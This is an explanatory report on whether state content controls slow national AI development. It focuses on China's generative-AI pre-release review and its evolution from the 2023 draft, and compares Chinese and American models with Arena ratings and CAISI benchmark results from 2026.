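# Do state content controls slow a country's AI? Evidence from China, the United States and Europe

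## What content controls are and how they could slow AI

Content controls are state rules about what information people may publish, read or generate. Governments first wrote them for the press, broadcasting and the internet, and in the 2020s began to apply them to artificial intelligence, above all to chatbots that compose their own answers. China has some of the earliest and most detailed of these rules for AI. American and European rules for AI models deal more with danger than with speech. People disagree about whether content controls weaken a country's AI, either by restricting what it may say or by delaying products until officials have checked them.

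Content controls take several forms. Content rules govern what a system may say. In April 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft under which chatbot makers had to ensure that their output, and the data behind it, was "true and accurate". Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, judged this requirement potentially impossible to meet. Release conditions govern what a developer must do before the public may use a product, such as running tests, filing documents or obtaining a licence. For example, Chinese developers whose algorithms could sway public opinion must enter them in a state registry and complete a security self-assessment. Information blocks govern what people can read. Around the twenty-fifth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, in June 2014, the Chinese state blocked almost all of the 100 popular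 websites whose accessibility Meicen Sun (2024) tracked in *Damocles's Switchboard*.

Conditions on releasing an AI system can be unrelated to speech. California's AI law requires companies to plan for a system that escapes human control or causes a large number of deaths, while China's rules concentrate on information control and data protection, according to *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star. Both kinds of condition may delay a developer's launch.

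### How developers build a frontier model, and where the rules act

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text and other material, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they feed this material to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable connection strengths called weights, or parameters. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

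Post-training is further training that makes the base model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct, as in mathematics and programming. They then add a chat interface, web search and filters, and release the result. They can keep the model's weights (its trained parameters) private and sell access, or publish them. Anyone can download and run a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it.

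A state that wants to keep a model from discussing a subject can pressure the developer at several of these points. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a conference paper on how techniques for making models safe can also serve censors, compares them roughly as follows.

| Point of control | What the developer does | Computing power needed | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Removes sites, keywords or viewpoints before training | Very high | Fundamental: the model never learns the material |
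| Post-training | Trains the model to refuse or to give an approved line | Moderate to high | Persistent, though further training can undo it |
| Live answers | Adds hidden instructions or a filter that blocks questions and replies | Negligible to moderate | Superficial |

The entry for pre-training data is based on the case where an actor must retrain a model to change it. A developer who is about to pre-train a model anyway pays only for the filtering, though the model also loses whatever the missing text would have taught it. An information block acts earlier, by limiting what engineers can read and what text is available. Pre-release review takes place after the model has been built.

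Outsiders can sometimes tell from a model's answers whether a control is an external filter or part of the model's training. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked models from the West, China and Russia about political figures and classified the refusals. An error message, or the same canned sentence in reply to many different questions, points to an external filter. Refusals in varied wording suggest that the model was trained to refuse. It is harder to detect when a model answers but leaves facts out, and they could infer this only by checking what most other models mentioned.

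Where a control is applied affects what it can damage. Models improve at mathematics and programming through rewards for checkable answers, which need no politically sensitive text. The behavior of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, is consistent with this. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes it as strong in mathematics and coding, but giving refusals or party-line replies on politics. However, the paper also notes that a sensitive sub-question inside a longer request can make the model drop its step-by-step reasoning.

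### Routes to a slowdown

Content controls could slow AI most directly by restricting training data. Early Chinese models, like many elsewhere, drew on freely available foreign models such as Meta's Llama, which was trained on Reddit, Wikipedia and other sources containing material that China censors. The 2023 draft of China's rules would have required all training data to comply with the state's information controls. According to The Star, this would have set Chinese companies back by months. Officials dropped the requirement, and the final rules applied the controls only to output that the general public could see. The best-known example of harm through data is therefore an estimate of the effect of a requirement that never came into force.

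Compliance also takes engineers' time. When the Chinese developer Zhipu AI filed to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors of a substantial burden from half a dozen or more AI regulations and said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant. The filing is good evidence that the burden exists but poor evidence of its size, because companies use such filings to list anything that might go wrong, and Zhipu gave no count of staff or hours.

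A release condition can delay income that would have paid for the next model. It can also delay learning, since developers study how people use a product and correct its faults. Chinese carmakers had prepared to mass-produce vehicles with automated driving systems, but regulators slowed approvals after a crash in March 2025 killed three students. The regulators were concerned with road safety, but a firm waiting on a political review would lose sales in the same way. AI developers can still use an unreleased model internally, including for their own research, which reduces the harm from a delay.

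The effect of weaker access to foreign knowledge is better measured. Meicen Sun describes how blocking a site such as Google Scholar affects researchers with no political aims. Some know of a foreign paper but cannot open it, others give up trying, and others never learn that it exists. After the 2014 wave of blocking, the quality of Chinese research, which she measured by later citations, fell by about 10 per cent, and by up to 15 per cent in the disciplines that rely most on published literature. The fall was 22 per cent relative to American researchers. Her data cover 31 disciplines and end in 2020, so they apply to AI only to the extent that AI researchers resemble those in other fields.

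The last route, through talent and founders, has the least evidence behind it. Someone who expects political trouble might start a company abroad or not start one at all. *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) recounts events between 2020 and 2022 that gave technology entrepreneurs in China reason to expect such trouble. The government imposed record fines and halted the payments company Ant Group's share offering at the last minute, and state entities took seats on company boards. But most of this was competition and financial policy, so even a proven exodus from those years would not show that content controls caused it.

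### Routes that could speed AI up

Controls can also help domestic firms. When Google becomes unavailable, users go to Baidu, a Chinese search engine, which then gains the record of what they search for. Meicen Sun found that within two to three years of the same 2014 wave, Chinese firms that rely heavily on data had gained about 26 per cent in revenue relative to other Chinese firms, and the most data-dependent ones more than 50 per cent. American data-intensive firms still did better than the Chinese ones over the period, so the advantage did not extend beyond the home market.

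A protected market can raise national income even while it makes consumers worse off. In *Blocking the Giants*, Ruiqi Sun (2026) used an economic model of the mobile app sector to simulate removing the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign sites. Chinese users gained, but profits moved from companies such as Tencent to companies such as Meta, and Chinese welfare fell overall by 0.146 per cent. This effect is small and concerns only the app sector, but it becomes relevant to AI if the protected firms spend their extra profits on research, which neither of the two studies tests.

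State demand works differently because a government that wants to monitor its population also buys AI. In the late 2010s the Chinese government deployed AI surveillance widely, and Chinese firms came to lead the world in facial recognition.

Regulation can also make it clearer to companies what they must do. The final Chinese rules of July 2023 were milder than the draft, and the Carnegie Endowment judged the technical standards that followed highly burdensome but clearer about how to comply. An earlier instruction that recommendation algorithms "actively transmit positive energy" was too vague to enforce. A firm can budget more easily for a strict test whose contents it knows than for an official's changing judgement. This is only a benefit compared with vaguer rules, since a country with no content rules would not need the clarity.

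### Papers, models and products

Arguments about whether a country has "fallen behind" often run together research output, model capability and public deployment.

Research output means papers, patents and the citations they attract. Information blocks plausibly affect it first, and Meicen Sun's 10 per cent finding covers only research output. A country can produce a lot of research and still lag in AI models. By the early 2020s China published more AI research than any other country, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that Chinese developers were behind.

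Model capability means what the best models can do. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They often express the distance between countries as a capability lag, which is how long one country's best model takes to match a level of ability that another's has already reached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use, caused partly by some models having seen the test questions in training. Capability can also spread without original research, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can close a gap cheaply but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

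Public deployment means that ordinary people can use the product. In March 2023 Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users only, so a count of public chatbots would have made China look further behind than its engineers were. A count of open-weight releases could mislead in the opposite direction, because a company may publish weights that foreigners download while its domestic service operates under tighter limits. These outcomes affect one another over time. Products bring in money and user feedback that developers use to build better models, so a long enough delay in deployment could lead to a loss of capability.

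### What would have happened otherwise

Whether a rule slowed a country's AI depends on how that AI would have developed without the rule. Economists call this alternative the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. It is unusually hard to reconstruct for national AI policy because a country changes its rules once, while much else is changing.

In China, several possible influences on AI overlapped from late 2022. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October, and ChatGPT appeared in November. China's economy grew by 3.1 per cent that year, and foreign investment turned negative in 2023. During this period the government drafted and then softened its rules for chatbots. The Carnegie Endowment judges that the first chip controls had only a modest effect, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied, but officials could not know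 this at the time. Political tension between the two countries was a further influence. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) studies how it affected the movement of science students between them, scientists' use of each other's work and their productivity.

A subtler difficulty is that the rules respond to the technology. The Carnegie Endowment argues that China's leaders tighten control when they feel strong in AI and loosen it when they feel behind. If that is right, strict rules will tend to appear in good years for Chinese AI, and a simple plot of strictness against success would make control look harmless or even useful. The cause of the recovery after 2023 is also unclear. Looser rules may have helped Chinese developers catch up, or the developers may have caught up by copying what already worked.

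Researchers often use difference-in-differences for such problems. This method compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a similar group that it doesn't affect. In a famous early use, Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in April 1992, with employment in neighbouring Pennsylvania, measuring both states in February and again in November. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) summarises the design. The comparison removes the effect of anything that changed employment equally in both states.

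In an invented example, country A introduces a pre-release review and country B does not. The best model in each country is scored out of 100 on the same benchmark a year before the review begins and a year after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (adopts the review) | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| Country B (no review) | 50 | 68 | +18 |

A's score rose by 12 points, from 20 to 32, while B's rose by 18, from 50 to 68. Had A gained as much as B, it would have reached 38, so the difference-in-differences estimate is that the review lowered A's score by six points: (32 − 20) − (68 − 50) = −6. A's rise alone would hide this loss, and the 36-point gap in the later year would overstate it, because 30 points of that gap were already there in the earlier year.

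The estimate depends on parallel trends, the assumption that without the review A would have gained the same 18 points as B. If a ban on chip exports also cost A five points in the same year, the review would account for only one point of the six-point shortfall. The choice of scale can also reverse the answer. A grew by 60 per cent and B by 36. If the two countries would otherwise have grown by equal percentages, A would have reached only about 27 without the review, so its actual 32 would suggest that the review helped.

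Researchers commonly check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the policy. This is useful, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that the check covers only that earlier period and that trends can diverge afterwards for unrelated reasons. The example has only one measurement before the policy and one after, so it has no earlier trend to check. The policy may also affect the comparison country. Noels and colleagues cite evidence that Western models avoid topics forbidden in China when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because censorship had shaped their training text.

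One country is a very small sample. If a single laboratory in country A has a lucky year, that luck counts in full toward the estimate, and there is no second country A to show how much scores vary by chance. *Inference with few treated units* (2025), a survey of statistical methods for this situation, notes that conventional margins of error can be much too narrow.

One way round this is to compare many firms or researchers within the country. Meicen Sun compared data-intensive Chinese firms with other Chinese firms and found no significant difference between them in the two years before the 2014 wave. She then looked for the reverse effect in 2008, when China briefly unblocked many sites for the Beijing Olympics. Data-intensive firms did worse relative to the others for a few quarters, as her theory predicted. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of two national averages, but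 it shows only how some firms did relative to others. A 26 per cent advantage over other Chinese firms would look the same in her comparison if those other firms had also lost money because of the blocking, so it doesn't measure the effect on the country as a whole.

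## China's pre-release review of AI services

China checks AI services for political content before the public can use them. A company that wants to offer a chatbot, or any other generative AI service (one that produces text, images, sound or video) that could sway public opinion, has to test it against the state's information rules and file the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. If content controls slow AI anywhere, this is a likely place to see it, because the check applies to the product itself and a company cannot reach Chinese consumers until the product passes.

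### From the April 2023 draft to the Interim Measures

The regulator built the review from existing requirements. As Angela Zhang recounts in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, security assessments for online services that could shape public opinion date from 2017 and 2018, and the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what users see next, added a registry. By February 2023 officials had barred Tencent and Ant Group from building ChatGPT into their platforms. On 11 April the regulator published draft rules for generative AI.

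The draft would have required output and data to be true and accurate, which might have been impossible. It would also have given providers three months to retrain any model that produced forbidden content.

Chinese scholars quickly held roundtables and published proposed amendments to the draft, and Baidu quietly lobbied for similar changes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Comments closed on 10 May. On 13 July the regulator and six other national bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The table draws on comparisons of the two texts by Angela Zhang and by Zou and Zhang (2025) in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*.

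| Subject | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Not limited to public services | Only services offered to the public in China |
| Generated content | Provider ensures that it is true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider ensures truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective measures to improve these qualities |
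| After illegal output | Retrain the model within three months | Stop and remove the output, correct the model and report, with no three-month limit |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end the service, even for breaches of commercial or social ethics | Act against illegal use only; a warning or a restriction may be enough |

The changes required providers to make a reasonable effort rather than guarantee a result. The regulator kept the core political requirements that services uphold "core socialist values" and not encourage subversion of the state. Economic officials may have influenced its decision to relax other rules. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, signed second, after the internet regulator, and the Carnegie Endowment treats the order of signatures as a rough measure of influence. The economy was weak, and ChatGPT had just shown that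 Chinese developers were behind. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar, wrote at the time that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security.

### What the Measures exempt

The narrower scope mattered most for AI development, because companies, universities and research institutes that build or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public fall outside the Measures. A developer can train a model, benchmark it and let its own engineers use it before any official reviews it. A mining company can likewise use a model to monitor equipment for faults without official review.

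Only public services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society must go through the security assessment and filing. Angela Zhang considers this a real relief for small firms. Others expected officials to interpret the phrase so broadly that it would cover nearly every public chatbot.

The exemption only partly protects a firm that plans to launch a chatbot later. Once the firm offers the service to the public, its duties extend back to how it built the model. The data and any underlying models must come from lawful sources, and the firm must work to improve the data's quality. Developers can do research without the review, but those planning a public launch have to consider it when choosing training data and wait for it before launching.

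### How a service passes the review

The Interim Measures did not specify the test. A standards committee associated with the regulator supplied the details in the Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service, issued in draft later in 2023 and in final form on 29 February 2024.

The work starts with training data. According to Ciel Qi's *AI in Chains*, a late 2023 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the draft standard told companies to assess their datasets and blacklist any in which more than 5 per cent of the content was illegal or harmful. The limit applied to whole datasets, so a collection of web pages with 6 per cent forbidden material would have to be excluded, including the 94 per cent that was acceptable. Providers also had to evaluate and certify the people who label their data, and Chinese companies commonly contract out that labelling.

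The company then tests the model's answers. According to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances*, companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should decline. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes thousands of questions on subjects ranging from inciting subversion to age discrimination, of which the model must answer at least 90 per cent "correctly".

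On a test of 2,000 questions, a model could give 200 unacceptable answers and still pass, which the April draft would not have allowed. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that regulators might accept such errors because a chatbot's unacceptable answer about Tiananmen reaches only one user, while a social media post can go viral.

Models may decline no more than 5 per cent of questions in the safety tests, but must reliably avoid the most sensitive subjects, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. They therefore have to distinguish forbidden questions from less sensitive ones and answer the latter acceptably. Building a model that can do this takes more work than blocking a list of banned words.

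Companies also need a list of thousands of sensitive keywords and questions, which they update every week. Officials ask the model their own questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping, and examine its training data and safety procedures. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the tests took months and involved trial and error. Some firms also replace problematic answers while the chatbot is running. A laboratory at Fudan University gave the chatbot of ByteDance, a leader in this technique, a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4 per cent, against 7.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The laboratory's test was not the official one, so these scores cannot be compared with the 90 per cent mark, but they show how much a model built without Chinese rules in mind would have to change.

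Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing", in which a company files its algorithm with the central regulator and its generative AI service with the provincial office. In practice the system works as a licence, since a company cannot offer the service to consumers until the regulator has registered it, although Qi took the algorithm filing to be due within ten days of launch, as a notification would be. An app that only connects to a model already on file has a lighter duty and registers with a local office, so building on someone else's approved model is much easier for a small firm.

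Re-filing could be the heaviest burden, because developers revise their models every few months. The draft standard required a new security review after each major update, and companies have ten days to report changes to the algorithm registry. Formal changes appear to be rare, however. The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded 133 new services and one changed filing in September and October 2026, according to its periodic notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). This may be because companies file new versions as new services, or because officials count few updates as major.

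### Delays and approvals

Sheehan writes that the tests at first slowed the deployment of Chinese models. Some companies waited several months for a decision. Others turned to industrial uses of AI because of the requirements. This may have been the larger loss, since counts of delayed launches leave out chatbots that companies never built. He doesn't say how many companies were in either group.

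The delay with the clearest dates is that of a foreign company, Apple. It began submitting parts of Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones and computers, in early 2025, and China paused the review that June, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*. Approval came in July 2026, about a year and a half after the first submission, and seven AI services that run on phones completed their filing that month, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. Apple used models from Alibaba and Baidu for the Chinese version, according to Financial Express' *Apple Intelligence gets regulatory nod in China*.

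This is strong evidence that a product was delayed, but it only weakly suggests that Chinese AI slowed down. iPhone owners went without the features and Apple may have sold fewer phones, but Alibaba and Baidu could keep improving their models. Sostav also gives no reason for the pause, and an American company's application could have stalled over trade as easily as over content.

Ordinary applicants now seem to wait less. In February 2026, Beijing officials announced that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months and that 216 large models in the city had completed the filing process, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The officials were reporting on their own performance, and the average doesn't show how long the slowest filings took. But their claim fits Sheehan's account, in which regulators had only a crude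 understanding of algorithms in 2022 and learned from years of meetings with companies.

The number of approvals has grown quickly. The regulator had 64 generative AI services on file in December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total reached 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026), 796 in February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*) and 1,245 on 31 October.

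| Period | New services on file | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 238 | 20 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 24 |
| March–August 2026 | 316 | 53 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 67 |

By the end of October, another 955 applications had registered locally because they run on models already on file. These figures count services rather than models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out, since one developer may file several services. The regulator's totals also leave out submissions that failed or that companies withdrew, so a rising total could reflect an easier test, better-prepared applicants or more applicants.

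### Rules added since 2025

Later rules mostly govern services already in use. Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require AI-generated material to carry a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file's metadata. The September 2024 draft also made online platforms responsible for checking what they distribute. Companies need to do some engineering work to comply, but they add the label after the model produces its output, so it has little effect on the model's capability.

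In April 2026 the regulator and four other departments issued interim measures for AI services that imitate human personality and conversation, such as companion chatbots. The measures make providers responsible for security from deployment to shutdown and bar them from passing records of users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). They came into force in July. That month the regulator published a new draft of the basic 2000 regulation on internet services. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) lists a new section on AI among the changes, including a ban on forcing people to use AI-driven services.

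Enforcement after release has grown too. Merits & Tree reports that the first phase of a 2026 clean-up campaign dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and removed over six million items of illegal information. Yet only 2,200 services had been filed or registered by October. Either regulators counted very small products in the campaign, or many AI products reach the Chinese public without going through the review.

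Some of the newest proposals favour developers. In November 2026 the National Data Administration published a draft that would let AI companies reduce or escape liability for harmful output by citing their compliance with the law and the reasonable precautions they took (etnet, *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展*, 2026). The Interim Measures began a retreat from strict guarantees, which the draft continues.

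### What commentators forecast in 2023

Several commentators thought these controls would hold China back. Stephen Roach, an economist at Yale University, made this argument soon after the April draft was released, in *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy*, published in the South China Morning Post. He argued that large language models depend on information, so a state that restricts information will end up with small models. He cited Freedom House, which gave China 2 points out of 35 for freedom of online content in 2022, against an average of 20, but conceded that nobody could measure the effect of censorship precisely. He added that the harder the regulator tried to control chatbots, the less they would produce.

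Ciel Qi wrote after the final Measures were issued and could draw on the draft security standard, so her forecast is more specific. She expected screening to narrow the training data and make models less capable, and compliance to take staff away from fixing faults and releasing new versions, especially at small firms. She also expected users to stay away, because the rules banned them, as well as companies, from generating harmful content and required companies to report anyone who used the service illegally. With fewer users, companies would have less income and less feedback. She did not call these effects inevitable, because the rules were "interim" and the government might soften them.

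Marianne Lu, then a student at Stanford University, replied to this kind of argument in a South China Morning Post article, *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown*. She wrote that censorship constrains public chatbots, but that most of the economic gain from AI would come from industrial systems such as Huawei's mining model, which uses cameras to monitor the ropes on mine cars and whose output contains no opinions to censor. She added that Chinese technology companies had long experience with information controls, and that many were outsourcing AI censorship to the contractors who already policed their social media platforms. Employees told her that officials treated AI more leniently than social media. She expected chip shortages and the departure of top researchers to matter more than censorship.

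In July 2024 Axios suggested that China's political demands could hold back its AI more than American chip restrictions. Six months later DeepSeek released R1. By mid-2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that Chinese models were months rather than years behind, according to a Barron's article in Mint.

Roach's conclusion was wrong, although the draft he was reacting to never came into force in that form. Qi was partly right about the burden, since firms waited and some left the field. But the burden did not keep all small firms out, as DeepSeek was a small, little-known start-up when it began to challenge American laboratories. A country's overall progress cannot settle the narrower question of whether filtering makes a model less capable.

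Her forecast about users was the most clearly wrong. China had 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025 and more than 700 million by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million*. But she assumed users could leave for foreign services, and the state blocks Western chatbots. The block also makes delay less harmful to Chinese firms, since a customer who cannot yet use Baidu's new chatbot cannot easily switch to ChatGPT. The same review in an open market might have driven users away, as she expected.

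Lu's general argument has held up better than its details. Chatbots became a mass product rather than a sideline, and asking questions is now the most common use of AI among Chinese internet users. Lu also saw talent as a weakness for China, but Sheehan now writes that China produces more top-tier AI researchers than any other country.

### Catching up under heavy rules

Sheehan's 2026 article makes the most direct case that rules and progress can go together. He wrote it the day after President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful models 30 days before release. Trump had cancelled a 90-day version two weeks earlier, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Sheehan answered that China had largely caught up during four years in which it had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulation in the world.

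He attributes the recovery to research talent and to large companies that had the engineers and equipment to build at scale, and does not claim that the regulation caused it. He argues that policy matters far less than these factors, but thinks China's way of regulating helped it to keep innovating. Officials issued narrow rules quickly, revised them and left much of the detail to technical standards that companies and researchers helped to write.

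China is a good counterexample to the claim that regulation is bound to make a country lose its place in AI. But catching up does not show that the rules did no harm. Sheehan himself reports waits and departures, and without the rules China might have caught up sooner, or with more companies competing. Neither he nor the people who forecast disaster in 2023 estimate the difference.

China's experience is also a poor guide to the effects of other kinds of rule. Its review is heavy when a service is released to the public but almost absent while a developer is building and testing a model, which is when the model gains its capabilities. Requiring a licence before a company could train a model, or use its own model internally, would impose a burden that Chinese developers have not faced. The American programme Sheehan was defending also concerns release and is much lighter than China's, so the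 comparison is fair in that case.

### The rules as a signal to industry

Angela Zhang, a law professor, interprets the same rules as support for industry. She argues that a law has "expressive power", meaning that it can show officials and investors what the leadership wants, regardless of what it requires. Between 2020 and 2022, the government's campaign against its technology companies had cut their market value by more than a trillion dollars, and investors were wary of AI. The regulator then published a severe draft of the rules and, after bargaining with other ministries, issued a much milder text. In her view, this showed that the officials who favoured growth had won. She sees a precedent in China's e-commerce law. Its 2017 draft had eight provisions on data protection, but legislators dropped most of them after companies lobbied, and the lenient result reassured the industry.

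Zhang and Sheehan disagree less than it appears. On intellectual property, privacy and liability, Zhang finds that the Measures mostly repeat existing law and offer the public little protection. Sheehan looks at the testing a company must do before release and finds it far heavier than anything in Trump's order. Both findings are consistent with a system that is strict about politics and relaxed about most other things.

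Investment figures give less support to the idea that the Measures restored investors' confidence. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to the Carnegie Endowment, even as DeepSeek was making headlines, and state-owned enterprises and local governments took the lead in investing. Weak growth and tension with the United States could explain the fall, and funding might have dropped further without the milder rules. Part of the reassurance also came from the regulator withdrawing a threat it had made three months earlier. Zhang acknowledges that interim rules are a weak promise, so she expects any advantage to be short-lived, and she warns that leniency could allow serious accidents.

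Some Chinese figures claim more than she does. Lu Wei, vice chairman of the Cyber Security Association of China, told Barron's that security "safeguards innovation". The internet regulator supervises his association, and he gave no measurements to support the claim.

### Control also follows capability

The state of Chinese AI has also shaped the rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which describes a cycle of tightening and loosening. From 2017 to early 2020 China saw itself as catching up, and it invested heavily and regulated little. Success in facial recognition and economic growth of 8.4 per cent in 2021 then gave the government the confidence to introduce its rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. After ChatGPT's release, officials loosened controls and put off a comprehensive AI law.

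Control tightened again after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. The government adopted the labelling rules in March, and provincial officials reportedly began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly handed over their passports.

The four years Sheehan covers therefore cannot show that heavy rules were harmless. China's regulation was heavy throughout by international standards, but the recovery from late 2022 to early 2025 came while officials were relaxing it.

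The cycle is a loose pattern based on only a few turns. Until 2025 technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, so nobody can tell which of them influenced officials. The dates do not always fit the pattern, either. The regulator published its draft labelling rules in September 2024, some months before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and approvals sped up in 2025 and 2026, when the pattern would predict more caution. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the faster approvals of 2024 to growing confidence that the state could control what chatbots say. Such confidence would let a government tighten its rules and approve more services at the same time. Officials were also still worried about falling behind. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) cites a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report that some hesitated to regulate too much in case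 China ended up with "second-tier status".

The period since early 2025 is therefore a harder test than the catch-up years, because stricter control now applies to companies near the frontier. Results so far are mixed. In July 2026, during the clean-up campaign, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American systems on independent tests. Sheehan thinks American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year, which he attributes to their greater capital and computing power.

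## How far China trailed the United States in 2026

Evaluators disagreed throughout 2026 about how far Chinese models trailed American ones. In April, Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). On 1 May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put China's strongest model about eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI calculated an average lag of seven months since 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

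All four estimates measure model capability, so they should show any damage if content controls weakened Chinese models rather than only delaying products. But the estimates don't all compare the same things. The British figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models in 2026, but it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

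### Arena ratings and the 2.7 per cent gap

Stanford's finding draws on Arena, a website where people type a question, read two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and choose the better one. Arena turns these choices into a rating for each model. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, was rated 1,503 and led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of the report. That puts the Chinese model at about 1,464, or 39 points lower.

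Ratings of this kind, often called Elo ratings after a system for ranking chess players, predict how often one model will beat another. If the higher-rated model leads by d points, its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). For d = 39 this is 1 / (1 + 0.80), or about 0.56, so people comparing the two models would prefer Claude's answer to the Chinese model's about 56 times in 100.

The 2.7 per cent lead is arbitrary because it depends on the rating scale's zero point, which is a convention, as it is for temperatures in Celsius. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the two models would stand at 503 and 464 and the lead would be 8.4 per cent. If it added 1,000, the lead would be 1.6 per cent. The win rate would be 56 per cent in every case, because the formula uses only the difference between ratings.

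The Arena gap was wider in March 2026 than in February 2025. DeepSeek-R1, rated 1,400, then trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4 per cent, or about six points, which corresponds to a 51 per cent win rate for o1. "Largely closed" is fair compared with 2023, when closed models led open ones on Arena by a very large margin. Tunguz (2026), an investor who charted these ratings, describes open and closed models running level for nearly a year after DeepSeek-R1, then a jump by American closed models from the start of 2026.

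Votes can also be nearly even when one model is much more capable than the other. If both answer a simple question correctly, people choose by tone, length or layout. Arena is therefore a good measure of which chatbot people prefer, but it is a poor way to tell which model can find a flaw in a large program.

Companies can also test selectively. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, found that a few large developers had privately tried many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. Meta tried 27 before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and each rating has a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high, half the gap between Claude and Dola-Seed. Arena's operators disputed parts of the study, and the study cannot show who tested selectively in 2026, so the direction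 of any error in the March ratings is unknown.

### CAISI's eight months and item response theory

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released on 24 April 2026, on nine benchmarks in five fields. These are some of the results, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
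| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
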